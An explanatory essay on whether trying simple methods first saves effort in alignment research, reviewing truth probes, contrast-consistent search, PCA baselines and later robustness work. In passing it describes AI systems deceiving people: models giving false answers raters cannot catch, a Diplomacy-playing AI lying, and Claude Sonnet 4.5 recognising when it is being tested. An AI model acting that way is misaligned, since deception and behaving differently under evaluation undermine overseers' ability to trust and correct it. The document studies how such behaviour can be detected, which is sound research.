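# Does trying the simple method first save effort in alignment research? The evidence

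## What the advice claims, and what would count as saving effort

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. Much of it consists of trying methods on trained language models, such as ways of detecting a lie or finding the cause of a strange answer. Researchers in the field often advise each other to try the simplest plausible method before they build or study a more complex one. They usually justify this rule, the simple-first norm, by saying that it saves effort. A simple check is a quick experiment to find out whether an existing simple method already does the job. It takes hours or days, while an elaborate method can take months to develop. If the simple method turns out to be good enough, researchers can spend those months on something else.

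*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, is a recent and detailed statement of the advice. The team, which Neel Nanda runs, studies what goes on inside language models. The essay recommends "method minimalism". A researcher with a concrete task should begin with prompting (changing the model's instructions), steering (adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs), probing (explained below), or reading the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Researchers should design something new only when these fail. The essay closes by suggesting roughly how long to try the simpler methods: "Spend a few days trying prompting, steering, and probes before reaching for fancy things."

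Despite the rule's name, the team welcomes complex methods that verifiably work. It also treats simplicity as relative to what a group already has, so a lab that has trained an advanced interpretability tool for other purposes should count that tool as standard equipment. The essay advises people who want to invent methods to first pick a well-motivated task, show that the standard methods fall short on it, find out why, improve on them, and then compare the result with the old methods again.

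The DeepMind team thinks researchers need the reminder because interpretability has "a strong bias" towards exciting, intellectually satisfying techniques, and it includes itself in this criticism. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) similarly complains that researchers commonly dismiss structured prompting as a mere hack. Several of the benefits on the team's list have little to do with saving effort. Simple methods need less computing power, which helps people outside the large companies. Each layer of complexity brings another setting to tune and more places for bugs, and nobody adopts a technique that is too complicated. The team does address effort when it says that the faster a method is to try, the more insight it yields per unit of time. But the essay's plainest warning about wasted months belongs to a neighbouring piece of advice, on setting a time limit for open-ended exploration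 (the team aims for two weeks), so it is easy to credit one rule with the benefits of the other.

### A probe for true sentences

One experiment illustrates most of the technical terms used in the later cases. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether activations differ systematically between true and false sentences. They wrote sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false), ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models, and recorded the activations at the full stop, where the model appears to collect information about the whole sentence. This represented each sentence as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

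A linear probe is a simple classifier on top of such points. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the sentence true if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights amount to a direction in the space. Marks and Tegmark's cheapest recipe for finding one, which they call mass-mean probing, is to average the activations of the true sentences, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

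θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Suppose a model had only two activations per sentence, averaging (4, 1) for true sentences and (2, 1) for false ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). If a new sentence has activations (3.5, 5), subtracting the midpoint (3, 1) leaves (0.5, 4), and using the direction as weights gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 1. The sum is positive, so the probe labels the sentence true. The second activation does not affect the result because its average is the same in both groups. Logistic regression, the more common way to train a linear probe, instead adjusts the weights step by step until they separate the labelled examples.

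Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, and it needs no labels. When Marks and Tegmark plotted their sentences along the top two directions, the true and false sentences separated visibly in the larger models. This worked partly because they had built datasets in which little besides truth varied. When they took activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the top directions sometimes grouped sentences by that word, so sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

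A probe's score means little without a baseline, the method that researchers compare a new one with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed a baseline for these datasets that needs very little compute. It is a classifier that sees only the words and letter sequences of each sentence and doesn't use a language model. On the city sentences it did no better than guessing (accuracy 0.46, where chance is 0.50). On sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" it reached 0.97 to 0.99, because the wording of the numbers reveals the answer, so a probe's score of 0.99 on those sentences is almost no evidence about the model's internals.

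Garg also looked at out-of-distribution tests, in which researchers apply a trained probe to a different kind of data than it was trained on. The table compares the accuracy of the wording-only baseline with that of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes on LLaMA-2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
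| "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "x is larger than y" | "x is smaller than y" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The Spanish result is impressive because a probe trained on number comparisons could judge vocabulary, where wording was no help. In the bottom row, the smaller model's probe got 93% of the "smaller than" sentences wrong. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that training can pick out a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. For example, "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a probe that has learned to detect association would tend to classify both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. Training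 on sentences together with their opposites reduces the problem.

Work on newer models has found the same problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were near perfect from the fourth layer onwards, yet between layers 4 and 10 they classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards. The fault disappeared in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports scores above 0.95 on familiar data in Llama-3.3-70B, but about 0.28, where guessing gives 0.5, for a probe trained on one kind of lying and tested on other kinds of true and false statement. Training on all the kinds at once fixed this. Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) presents evidence that different tasks mostly have unrelated truth directions, while *Probing the Geometry of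 Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. Either way, the choice of test data can change whether a simple method appears to work, so a quick check on the wrong data may be worthless.

### Three claims in one piece of advice

People who recommend the simple-first norm tend to make three claims together, and each needs its own evidence:

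- **The performance claim:** simple methods often match complex ones.
- **The saving claim:** checking this early saves work.
- **The norm claim:** a shared rule, as opposed to the judgement of good researchers, produces the saving.

All three claims appear in the DeepMind team's material. Nanda made one performance claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, calling probes a simple, boring technique that works, and another in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the essay. In the talk, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary) did worse than steering and linear probes when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. Nanda also made the saving claim there, saying that most research directions lead nowhere, so a researcher needs something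 that helps them "fail fast". The essay's appeal to readers to begin their next project this way presupposes the norm claim.

Marks and Tegmark's results show that one of the first two claims can hold without the other. On the larger models, their simple method, which subtracts one average from another, generalised about as well as logistic regression and a more intricate method that works without labels. When they used the resulting directions to push a model into calling false sentences true and true ones false, the simple method did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is good evidence for the performance claim, but Marks and Tegmark saved no effort themselves, because they ran every method to the end. The result may have spared later researchers some work, but confirming that would require looking at what they did.

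The effort saved by an early check is the work that people would have done without the check and did not do because of it, minus the work of the check itself. The performance claim doesn't establish either amount. Even if simple methods matched complex ones nine times out of ten, an early check might still save nothing, because teams carried on regardless or because the complex method would have taken only an afternoon. Conversely, a three-day check that prevents a 120-day project once in forty attempts saves as much time as it takes, although the simple method loses the other thirty-nine times. A check can also end a project that should have continued. If a team drops a complex method that would have proved better, the check has caused a false stop, and the team has lost a result in exchange for the days it saved.

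A commenter on DeepMind's Alignment Forum essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a similar worry, arguing that asking researchers to justify work by its expected impact steers them away from important discoveries, which often start from open-ended curiosity. This objection is more about the whole pragmatic programme than the choice of methods. The DeepMind team partly accepts it. In an appendix, they grant that strict time limits might sacrifice breakthroughs, but argue that many researchers err towards persisting too long with unproductive work.

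The norm claim is the hardest of the three to support, and the DeepMind essay's lead example fits it awkwardly. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at noticing when it was being tested, which spoiled the tests. A team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic partly suppressed this with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, and the essay presents the episode as a victory for method minimalism. By its account, however, the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. The DeepMind researchers attribute his team's success to early access to new models and to "great research taste". They accept both as good reasons to relax their guardrails on curiosity, but doubt that many readers qualify.

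Those guardrails are time limits and objective tasks, so the passage does not exempt anyone from trying simple methods. But it describes experts who chose a simple method through judgement, with no sign that they were following a rule. A rule might well help less experienced people more. Testing this would require comparing researchers who follow the norm with similar researchers who do not. Otherwise, the norm could get credit for quick checks that good researchers might have run anyway.

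### Four questions for every case

No such comparison is needed to learn something from individual projects, provided each one faces the same questions:

1. **Was the simple check available at the start?** A method that appeared later, or that needed data nobody had yet, could not have saved the original team anything.
2. **Did the team run it and report the result?** A check that an outside critic runs after publication may correct the literature, but the original work is already over.
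3. **Did anyone change course because of it?** This means a project that someone dropped, shrank or redirected, with some sign that the check was the reason.
4. **What record exists of the effort spent before and after?** Dated logs, staff time or computing bills would be best. Recollections, such as the DeepMind team's account of the time it lost on sparse autoencoders, are weaker but still count for something.

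The same questions apply to another of Garg's comparisons. In 2024 Chen and colleagues published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. Garg's classifier, which again used only the wording of the conversations, scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Chen and colleagues could have run this check at the start, since it needs only the text and the labels, and classifiers built on word counts are much older than language models of this kind. Garg ran it two years after the probes appeared, too late to affect the project that produced them. The comparison doesn't show that anyone changed course, and both sets of results are accuracies, with no record of time spent. The case therefore supports the claim about performance but isn't evidence for or against the claim about saving effort.

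Even the support for the performance claim depends on what the task was. Chen and colleagues wanted evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user, which a word counter cannot provide. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish such a representation nor rule it out, because language models (GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself) wrote the conversations expressly to reveal each attribute. If Chen and colleagues had run the word-counter check in their first week, they might have looked for conversations that reveal less about the user, which could easily have meant more work.

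## Finding truth without labels: how simple methods matched contrast-consistent search

Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on sentences labelled true or false. People can't write such labels when they can't judge the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this situation. CCS looks for a truth direction in a model's activations without using labels. The paper also reports that two much simpler methods came close to matching CCS on the same data.

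Contrast-consistent search was meant to address a weakness in how developers train language models. A model trained to imitate human writing also learns human mistakes, and one trained to produce answers that people rate highly may learn to give false answers that the raters can't catch. In either case, the model could represent the truth internally while its output is false. More labels wouldn't help, because the people writing them can't tell which answers are false. In a companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns stated the larger hope that unsupervised methods, which learn without labels, scale better than supervised ones and may let researchers recover "superhuman beliefs" from a network.

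The paper gives the example of an AI that has learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to one another. Such a system might send a false message while its activations still distinguish true from false, and a method like CCS might detect the difference. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on deliberate lying because they knew of no existing setup for studying it. They tested it on ordinary questions with known answers and used the answers only for scoring.

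Contrast-consistent search is based on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a model's activations would share. If a statement is true, its negation is false. So one might find the truth direction by searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.

### How CCS works

The researcher first builds contrast pairs by writing out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). For film reviews, the two endings might be "Positive" and "Negative". One of the two texts must be true, but the researcher does not need to know which. The researcher then runs both through the language model and records the activations at the last word.

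The second step is to normalise each half separately. The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with truth. To remove this difference, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each text's activations, then does the same for the "No" texts. The remaining numbers describe how each text differs from a typical text with the same ending.

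The third step is to train a linear probe on these normalised activations. This probe adds a constant b to its weighted sum and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1, written p(x), which is supposed to be the probability that text x is true. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

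confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the "Yes" text about cats and 0.2 to the "No" text. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1², or 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Both losses are necessary. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is useless but perfectly consistent, so only the confidence loss penalizes it, by 0.25. A probe that outputs 0 for every text has no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1. The total is zero only when one text in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

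Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from different random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 in the cat example. They counted an average above 0.5 as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other.

The last step is to decide which of the probe's outputs means "true". A probe that gives every true text 1 and every false text 0 has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that gets them all backwards. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without identifying which is true and which is false. The paper describes a way to identify them without labels. Joining two statements from opposite groups with "and" makes a false statement, because one of them is false, so the group where the combined statement lands is the false one. In their evaluations, however, Burns and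 colleagues simply scored each set of predictions both ways round on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. This uses a small amount of label information and guarantees that no probe scores below 50%.

### The comparison in the original paper

The experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The main baseline was to ask the model directly and take the answer to which it assigned the higher probability, after adjusting the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. Averaged over five models, this baseline got 67.2% right and CCS got 71.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels, which the paper treats as a ceiling, reached 83.7%.

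The two simpler methods use the same contrast pairs and normalisation as contrast-consistent search. Both subtract the activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text, which gives one list of differences per question. One method runs PCA on these lists and sorts the questions by whether they score above or below zero on the top component, without a consistency loss or repeated training runs. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters.

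| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of these five | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 90.5 |
| PCA on differences | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 69.2 | 58.9 |
| Bimodal salience search | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 69.8 | 76.7 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
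| Logistic regression (labels) | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 90.5 |

PCA's accuracy of 69.2% is 97% of CCS's 71.2%, but this ratio overstates how close they are, because random guessing on questions with two equally common answers gets 50%, which is already 70% of CCS's accuracy. Measured from 50%, PCA has a margin of 19.2 points and CCS one of 21.2, so PCA reaches about 91% of CCS's margin. For bimodal salience search, the two figures are 98% and 93%. PCA does worse when the baseline is direct questioning, which CCS beat by 4 points in the paper's headline result. PCA beat it by 2 points, or half as much.

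The size of the gap also depends on which models are included. Burns and colleagues left the sixth model, T0, out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which inflates the accuracy of its direct answers. That is a good reason to exclude T0 when comparing CCS with direct questioning, but less obviously one when comparing CCS with PCA, since both read the model's activations. PCA did badly on T0, and including it would bring the averages to about 72.3% for CCS and 67.5% for PCA, a gap of almost 5 points. On RoBERTa, by contrast, PCA was ahead by 2.5 points. A table in the paper's appendix lists slightly higher averages for the simple methods, 70.1% and 70.2%, which would raise PCA's share of CCS's margin over chance to 95%. CCS's accuracy also varied less across different wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 4.7 for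 PCA.

CCS therefore seems to have a small but real advantage, at least on these models. Burns and colleagues were open about how small it was, noting in their introduction that researchers can often find truth by taking the top principal component of a slightly modified set of activations. They presented this as good news about language models, because if such a simple method can find truth, then truth must stand out in the activations. The results support that reading, but they also raise the question of what the new loss function contributed, which the paper discusses much less.

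### Why PCA comes so close

The machine learning researcher Scott Emmons took up that question in May 2023, using the accuracies that Burns and colleagues had published and running no new experiments. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reports that Emmons pointed out the simple methods were 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance. Emmons had noticed that other researchers kept explaining CCS by its logical consistency and almost never mentioned the pairs.

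A few lines of algebra show why the result is less of a coincidence than it looks. Pick any direction in the space of activations. Let X be the score of a question's "Yes" text along that direction, and Y the score of its "No" text. PCA on the differences finds the direction for which X − Y varies most from question to question. By the standard formula for the variance of a difference,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

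Because of the normalisation step, X and Y both average zero. The variance of each is then just its average square, and their covariance is the average of their product. Writing E for an average over all the questions,

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms measure confidence, since they are large when scores are far from zero in either direction. The last term measures consistency. It adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which means a statement and its negation get opposite scores.

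Suppose every text scores either 1 or −1. If the two texts in a pair always get opposite scores, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If they always get the same score, as they would along a direction that tracks what the question is about, the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If they instead get opposite scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the variance is only 0.04. So PCA on contrast pairs already favours confident and consistent directions, although nobody designed it with logic in mind.

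PCA favours features with a large spread in the activations, whereas a CCS probe can compensate for a small spread with larger weights. CCS also learns the constant b, which shifts the boundary between the two answers, while the PCA version fixes the boundary at zero. Emmons suspected that this constant, rather than the consistency loss, might account for the remaining gap. He proposed comparing the methods on a score that does not depend on where the boundary lies.

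The two texts in a pair are nearly identical apart from which one is true, so using pairs also automatically controls for most other differences, which Marks and Tegmark did by hand when they built their datasets.

This makes the case a less clear example of a simple method matching a complex one. PCA is more than a century old, but Burns and colleagues introduced contrast pairs of this kind. The nearest precedent they cite, a 2016 study of gender in word representations, relied on labelled pairs. A team looking in early 2022 for an existing simple way to find truth without labels would not have found PCA on contrast pairs. Researchers could run the simple check only once the contrast pairs, half of the new method, existed. The check could then test whether the other half, the loss function, was worth having.

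### Probes with no training at all

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested an even simpler method, measuring the accuracy of untrained CCS probes with random starting weights. The test used two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reaches at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the untrained probes averaged about 75%.

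Random weights can beat 50% partly because of how Burns and colleagues chose the sign. A probe that is right 25% of the time counts as right 75% of the time once its answers are swapped. But this can't be the main explanation, because with 400 test questions, as in most of the original paper's datasets, a free choice of sign would improve pure guesswork by only about 2 points on average. The rest has to come from the activations. In his reply to Roger, Burns took the result as further evidence that accurate directions can be very salient. It also fits Emmons's argument that, on easy datasets, even an arbitrary direction picks up much of the difference between right and wrong answers once the pairs are built and normalised.

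Roger concluded that CCS was better than random "but not by a huge margin". Burns disagreed with the phrasing because raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors fivefold, which he considered a large margin. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. But he agreed that future work should compare methods with random probes instead of a 50% coin toss.

Both descriptions of the numbers are correct, but they suit different purposes. Errors matter most to someone who wants to use the classifier, and a fivefold cut is substantial. Accuracy above chance is a better measure of how much the training contributed. CCS scored 45 points above a coin toss in such a case, while an untrained probe scored 25 points above it. The random-probe baseline takes almost no effort to run, and it changes how to interpret a score of 75% on those datasets. That score looked like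 a success before Roger's test, which showed that a probe could reach it without training.

Roger also tested whether CCS finds one special direction or one of many. The test involved training twenty probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, so no probe could reuse an earlier direction. For probes trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the whole series. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

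Roger read this as evidence of many truth-like features, which would make it hard to tell which one corresponds to what the model believes. Burns replied that the twenty probes might all be sorting the questions into the same two groups. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them. In Roger's own toy example, all the true texts are at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all the false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), so each coordinate separates them perfectly on its own.

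Another of Roger's measurements supports Burns on this point, but not CCS. Roger computed the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, the same subtraction that Marks and Tegmark later used for the probe that needed the least computation, and removed that direction from the data. CCS and logistic regression both dropped to about 50% accuracy. So one direction did contain all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, and CCS had not found it. Finding it by subtraction requires labels, but Burns suggested using CCS's own predictions as stand-in labels and taking the difference between the averages of the two resulting groups.

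The most awkward result for the logic behind CCS was that, on questions they had not trained on, its probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4, which has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. CCS probes often rated both the "Yes" and the "No" version of a question as true, or both as false, but still gave the right answer overall because they tended to score the correct version higher. Consistency can therefore hardly be the reason for their accuracy. Burns answered that he cared more about accuracy than loss, and that the split between training and test questions matters less for a method that uses no labels, since one can always add the new questions to the training data. That is a fair defence of CCS as a way of sorting questions, but it does little to support the original argument that logical structure would lead the search to the truth.

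### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The earlier criticism was that a simpler method would have done about as well as CCS. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research made the more serious argument that neither CCS nor the simpler methods search for knowledge at all.

They began with a short proof that the loss does not favor truth over any other yes-or-no property of a question. For any such property, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. One output is then always 1 and the other 0. They add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and the smaller one is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe therefore has the best possible loss, and its averaged answer to each question is h. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰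 ways to divide a thousand questions in two, and a probe for any of them can reach this same loss.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe, whatever its loss, there is another with exactly the same loss that reports an arbitrary property instead. (This proof uses a slightly corrected confidence loss, because the original version pulls probabilities downwards for no good reason.)

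As the paper states, the theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a weighted sum of activations can implement them or that training would find them. A real model probably has no direction for whether the number of letters is even, for example. But the proof removes the theoretical reason to expect CCS to find truth. Which feature it finds must then depend on the model, the prompt and the details of training, and only experiments can show which one that is.

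The DeepMind team's first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair consisted of two prompts containing the same review, one stating that its sentiment was positive and the other that it was negative. In the modified version, the team added a word to the end of both prompts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They then trained 50 CCS probes from different starting weights and ran PCA and k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters.

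With the ordinary prompts, all the unsupervised methods did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the prompts, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS probes fell into two groups, and a substantial number of them detected the added word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained information about sentiment, but it was no longer the most prominent feature.

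A word shared by both halves of a pair can produce a low CCS loss, even though the two halves have to get opposite scores. The probe in the proof does this by giving a high score to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low score to the other two combinations. Subtracting the average of each half doesn't remove this pattern, because high and low scores are equally common in each half. Truth has the same form in these reviews, since the true texts are those with "positive" after a good review or "negative" after a bad one, so a normalisation step that removed one pattern would presumably remove the other.

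Real data is unlikely to have "banana" at the end, so the next experiment used something more plausible. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and then said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods again predicted the actual sentiment poorly, but they predicted Alice's stated opinion with high accuracy. This time the CCS probes did not split into separate groups.

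Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text. This explanation fits the results as well as the idea that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. Either explanation is equally bad for anyone hoping to find the model's own knowledge.

A third experiment used worked examples instead of an inserted answer. The task was to choose the topic of a short passage. In the examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she got those wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. On new passages about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, so this time the simpler methods were more robust than CCS, although plots of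 the activations showed that Alice's view formed a visible grouping that they could have picked up.

The effect was not universal. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training to follow instructions, was less affected by the distractions, and the methods followed Alice's opinion only after the team had her repeat it several times. On the topic dataset with "Banana" and "Shed" added, PCA and k-means did well on the real answer because it happened to be more prominent than the added words. Burns and colleagues had also kept only the lowest-loss probe out of ten, whereas the DeepMind team reported all 50, which makes CCS look more erratic. These exceptions fit quite well with the paper's main claim that the methods find whatever stands out most, which is sometimes the truth.

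Ordinary changes to a prompt's wording also affected accuracy. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. On Chinchilla, accuracy on these questions was poor with a plain prompt and better with one that said to read each question literally, especially for PCA and k-means. CCS was meant for researchers without labels, who have no principled way to choose between such prompts because they can't check which one works.

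Finally, the team compared the predictions of CCS and PCA question by question. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every combination of model and dataset they checked, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this calculation would predict from their accuracies. This is stronger evidence than the averages in the original paper, because methods with similar scores could be succeeding on different questions, but these two largely gave the same answers. On Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means were also at least as accurate as CCS overall, and varied less from one run to the next.

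### What a comparison with PCA could and could not reveal

CCS failed in two ways. Its new loss function added little to what PCA already did with contrast pairs. The whole approach, including PCA, also finds the most prominent feature that divides the questions, whether or not that feature is truth.

Comparing CCS with PCA directly exposes the first failure but doesn't reveal the second. The two methods tie whether both pick up Alice's opinion or both pick up the truth. A researcher with labels would notice that both had dropped to 50% accuracy. In the intended use, without labels, a researcher could easily mistake the agreement of two differently motivated methods for confirmation.

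Acting on the comparison would not have avoided the deeper problem either. Since PCA did nearly as well, Emmons naturally recommended using it. He thought contrast pairs were the exciting part of the paper and that someone building on it should start with PCA on the differences. This was sensible advice on the evidence available in May 2023, and it would have saved people from tuning a loss function they didn't need. But anyone who followed it to find out what models believe would still have faced the problem that the method can pick up an irrelevant feature, such as whether a prompt contains "banana" or "shed".

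The test that did expose the second failure also took little work, since it only required adding a word to some prompts and running the same code again. It isn't an example of trying the simple method first, because it doesn't compare CCS with anything simpler. It tests the claim that CCS finds truth by giving it something else to find. Burns and colleagues had run a similar test, putting absurd questions and answers in front of the prompt (for instance, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon) to see whether this would make CCS less accurate. UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. But that prefix was the same for every question, so it could not give CCS another way to divide them. The random words did, which is why the later result was damaging even though the earlier one had been reassuring.

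Farquhar and colleagues expect the deeper problem to remain for methods that come after CCS, because a capable model may represent the beliefs of many different people and characters, all as logically consistent as its own. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, tested existing and new techniques against three realistic difficulties and found that none worked reliably on all three.

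On the narrower question of whether CCS's loss function was worth building on, the simple check, PCA, worked as its advocates would want. It could be run as soon as the contrast pairs existed. The original team ran it and published the result in the body of the same paper, with a sentence about it in the introduction. Emmons's argument five months later relied on figures from that paper. The PCA result was already in print when people worked on CCS after 2022, whether they were extending it or trying to turn it into a lie detector, so the lack of a simple check doesn't explain whatever went wrong afterwards.

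## What researchers went on to do after the simple result was known

If publishing a simple check saves effort, later research should reflect that. Burns and colleagues published the PCA result in December 2022, and Emmons drew attention to it in May 2023, but researchers kept working on CCS for at least three years after Burns's paper. Some of this work would have seemed to have little point to someone who took the PCA result seriously, but several of the later teams used PCA themselves.

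### VINC-S, a project that began with the simple method

The fullest account of any follow-up comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group known for its open language models. In spring 2023, a team of researchers from EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make CCS more robust. CCS's results varied a lot between training runs, datasets and models, so getting a good probe could take many attempts. The team started from PCA on contrast pairs rather than from CCS itself, and it knew why PCA worked. One member, Nora Belrose, had shown Emmons the algebra by which PCA favours confident and consistent directions.

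The new method was called VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. PCA on contrast pairs already rewards variance (confidence) and negative covariance (consistency), but it always weights them equally. VINC-S gives each its own weight and adds terms for invariance and supervision.

Paraphrase invariance means that rewording a statement should not change whether it is true. VINC-S takes several wordings of each statement and penalises directions along which their scores differ. If three wordings score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 along one direction, their variance is about 0.13. If all three score 0.6 along another, the variance is zero, so this term penalises only the first direction, even though the average score is the same. When some trustworthy labels exist, the supervision term rewards directions that put the average true statement far from the average false one.

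For a direction w of length 1, VINC-S maximises

α × variance + β × invariance + γ × negative covariance + σ × supervision

where the researcher chooses the four weights, and invariance is minus the average variance within each set of paraphrases. Every term is a quadratic function of w, so the whole sum can be written as wᵀAw for a single matrix A. The best direction is then the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software computes directly. This removes the random starting weights that made CCS unpredictable. It also makes the simple baselines special cases. Setting α equal to γ and the other weights to zero gives the PCA method, while using only σ gives the difference in means, the subtraction that Marks and Tegmark used.

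To test the method properly, the team needed models that represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had built a set of these for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, and Belrose and Mallen worked on both projects. The models were trained on twelve tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 24 + 31 = 65 true. In the main test, researchers train a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and apply it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates the situation CCS was meant for, in which people can check easy answers but need the truth about hard ones from a model they don't trust.

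EleutherAI scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over all the tasks and layers, the best VINC-S settings reached 0.648, the difference in means 0.630 and the PCA method 0.611. VINC-S was therefore about a third further above chance than PCA, but only 0.018 ahead of the difference in means. The best settings were also chosen from a sweep over many combinations of weights, which tends to inflate the top score. EleutherAI called the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful" but published it in the spirit of transparency.

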